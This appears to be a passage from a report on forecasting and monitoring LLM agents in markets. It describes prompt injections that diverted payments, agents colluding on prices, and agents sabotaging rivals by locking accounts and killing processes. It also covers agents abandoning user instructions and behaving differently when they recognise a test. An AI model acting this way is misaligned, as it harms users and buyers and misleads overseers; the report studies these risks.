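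It's less clear how much the habit costs a customer. Taking the first of several equally good offers costs nothing and saves time. A forecaster would want to know how much cheaper a later offer must be before the agent waits for it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of a marketing cue in a similar way, as the extra price it can offset. It too found a strong bias toward whatever came first, and recommends that every test based on choices control for it. *PriceBench* (2026) goes further and treats a model that can't overcome the first-offer effect as having no identifiable preferences about price or quality.

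The team also let businesses put manipulative text into their descriptions. The tactics were false claims about awards and popularity, warnings that rivals' food was unsafe, and two strengths of prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, injection often sent every payment to the manipulator.

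Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole market on 2026 models, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. The market was also static. Businesses didn't learn to answer faster or rewrite their descriptions, and customers didn't stop using agents that had chosen badly. A forecaster would have to add the sellers' reactions, for instance by including a fast-answering seller and a low-priced one in a payoff table.

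### Price coordination and sabotage in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments the company ran on its Claude models. Two of the experiments involve agents whose interests conflict.

In the first, three to eight agents sold the same product in a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they began to collude almost at once. In round 1, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the team removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

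The explicit agreements are plain evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because identical sellers in a Bertrand game also charge the same price when they compete, at or just above cost. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but does not report the price level or the number of runs. An operator who saw the same pattern would compare the price with cost, and could then force one agent to undercut.

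In the second experiment, three copies of one model worked on the same server. Each had instructions to translate a program into a different language, and none knew at first about the others. Only one could get what it wanted. Over four hours, agents on every model tested came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They locked the others' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

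The outcome depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to keep whichever version ran fastest. The agent with the Rust version looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their own users' instructions. A forecaster who had fitted a model of conflict to Opus 4.6 would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5, although the task and the payoffs were the same.

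Thirty copies of one model in one simulation may be closer to a single observation than to thirty, because agents can make the same choices. When 30 copies of a model started a programming project together, 18 gave their working branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time.

A group of agents can also do worse than a single agent. Anthropic gave each of four agents a different set of facts about a choice, such as whom to hire, so that the facts common to all four pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of episodes, and groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent.

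### Errors in the test itself

A test can also produce a clear, surprising and false result. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their earlier release against the raw transcripts and withdrew much of it. That first version, from March 2026, covered 1,855 games among seven models.

The main fault was a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) per reply. Models that reason at length before answering often used up the limit and returned nothing. The software that read the replies then filled in a fixed action without warning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that action was to defect, and 78 percent of the moves recorded for the model Kimi K2 Thinking were defections filled in this way. The first release had credited the model with strategic timing. In an auction, the software filled in half the bidder's value, which is the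 equilibrium bid, so a model that didn't answer appeared to bid perfectly. The substitutions also distorted the ratings of the models that did answer, because the software had chosen some of their opponents' moves.

The second fault was a wrong equilibrium. In one game, each of two players draws a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3. A player who challenges a bluff takes 4 from the bluffer, but one who challenges an honest claim loses 2 to the honest player. Challenging therefore breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff, since 4 × 1/3 = 2 × 2/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed for the correction, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number. So they bluff in one third of all rounds, and in two thirds of those where they hold 3 or less.

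Two unrelated errors made the first release appear to confirm the theory precisely. It solved a game with different payoffs, so its target was bluffing in 34 percent of the rounds with a low number, when the correct target was 67 percent. The software also recorded each empty reply as a claim of 1, which is never a bluff. With those replies counted, the bluffing rate fell to 34.4 percent by the last two rounds, and the release reported that the models had converged on the target. Among real replies, the rate was 52 percent.

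Because of a third error, the first release reported that bluffing disappeared when the prompt described the game in more formal terms. The reworded prompts had left out a field that the analysis needed, and the analysis counted the missing data as zeros. With the right data, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 percent of the time under every wording, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8 percent to between 65 and 67 percent.

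After the corrections, the team held out 30 percent of the games and compared forecasts of whether a player with a low number would bluff. For GPT-4o-mini, a forecast using its own average bluffing rate had a log loss of 0.36 nats per choice, compared with 0.69 for the logit model, which was no better than a coin toss, and 1.02 for a constant rate of two thirds. For Claude Haiku, which bluffed 73 percent of the time on average, the constant rate did as well as its own average. But Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 (88 percent) than with a 1 (50 percent), whereas in equilibrium a player with a 3 never bluffs.

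The logit model deserves a better test than this one. The team discloses that the model's payoff formula still comes from the game that the first release described by mistake. The model's poor score is therefore at least as much evidence against that formula as against the idea that errors are rarer when they reduce the payoff more.

Most of these errors would have shown up in a few cheap checks:

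- Save every raw reply and record an empty or unreadable one as missing, never as an action.
- Compare a sample of recorded actions with the raw replies for each model.
- Run the whole pipeline on scripted players whose behaviour is known, including one that never answers.
- Compute the equilibrium from the payoffs in the code, and confirm that the prompt gives the players the same rules and the same information.

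It helps to set such checks before seeing any results. Researchers did this in a market test on Claude Opus 4.8, described in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), and the checks caught faults in the first pass of one experiment. They limit their conclusions to one model family and markets of 12 to 20 agents, which is about as broad as a test of this size can support.

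### From the test to the live market

A forecast that passes a sound test can still fail in use because the agent or its surroundings have changed. Vendors replace models every few months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o-mini after Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their data, and Google has withdrawn another of the seven models they tested. An operator can prepare by keeping a fixed set of market situations and replaying it whenever a model, prompt, tool or memory format changes. If an agent makes a particular choice in 84 of 100 replays of one situation, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a later fall to 70 percent is probably a real change.

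An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Some of Gemini's replies in Foster's experiment, for example, named the economists who had run the game on people. This biases a forecast if the agent then behaves differently. Suppose a pricing agent sets high prices half the time in the live market but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 40 percent of trials. It would then set high prices in only 30 percent of trials. To check for this, the forecaster can replay situations from the live market and compare the agent's choices with its original ones. She can also vary details that give a test away, such as round numbers, sellers named A and B, or a prompt that mentions an experiment. If such details change the prices, she should base her forecast on the most realistic version, even if she can't tell whether the agent recognised the test.

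Sometimes the agent behaves as it did in the test, but the market puts it in different situations. Suppose it sets a high price 90 percent of the time after its rival sets a high price, and 20 percent of the time after its rival sets a low one. If the two cases were equally common in the test, it set a high price in 55 percent of rounds. In a live market where rivals set high prices only one week in five, it will do so 34 percent of the time. The overall forecast of 55 percent is then wrong even though both conditional forecasts were right, which is a good reason to state forecasts conditionally.

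Other differences are harder to correct for, since a live market has human buyers, new sellers and agents that can influence one another in ways no one planned. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents in a 2026 attack used methods that other agents had posted on a message board, and might have failed without them. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends testing in stages, with the potential for harm increasing gradually. For the marketplace, this could mean starting in simulation, then having agents propose prices that nobody posts, then letting them price a few cheap products, and finally the whole catalogue. The second stage can show how the agents choose prices but not where prices will end up, because rivals don't react to the proposals.

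### What to monitor and when to give a prediction up

Once the agents are live, the operator needs to record each agent's inputs and raw replies, the prices buyers paid after discounts, and the versions of the agent's model, prompt, tools and memory. She should track the average price, the conditional rates, and the share of empty or unreadable replies, because a rise in that share can look like a change of strategy.

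A forecast should be suspended immediately after some events, even if it has not yet scored badly. One is the release of a new model version, unless replaying the situations gives the same results as before. Others are a change in the fees or the search ranking, a new tool that lets agents see more, and the arrival of a large seller whose agent nobody has tested.

For slower changes, she can set a rule in advance that compares her forecast with a specific rival forecast. Suppose she predicts that a seller will price low in 90 percent of weeks, while the rival forecast is 60 percent. Each week she adds ln(rival's probability / her probability) for the price the seller actually set. A low price adds ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 and a high price adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. If her forecast is right, the total has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching ln 20, or about 3.0. Three high prices in a row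 are enough to reach it. If the seller really prices low only 60 percent of the time, the total grows by about 0.31 a week on average, so she would typically detect the error in about ten weeks.

The 5 percent guarantee holds only if her probabilities take account of what has already happened and she doesn't count sellers using the same model as independent. If fifty agents raise prices on the same morning, they may be reacting to one model update, so she should count them as one surprise.

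When the total crosses the threshold, she should start with the easiest check, which is to read the raw replies, since a broken parser can make the agents appear to follow any strategy. Next she should check the payoffs and the information, which a coupon, a new cost or a leaked price can change even if the agents haven't changed. If these checks find nothing and the conditional rates have changed, the model of behaviour is wrong and she should stop using it, including as support for any rule she chose because of it. Until she has fitted and tested a new model, the agents' average over recent weeks is a safer forecast, though it doesn't show how they would respond to a new rule.
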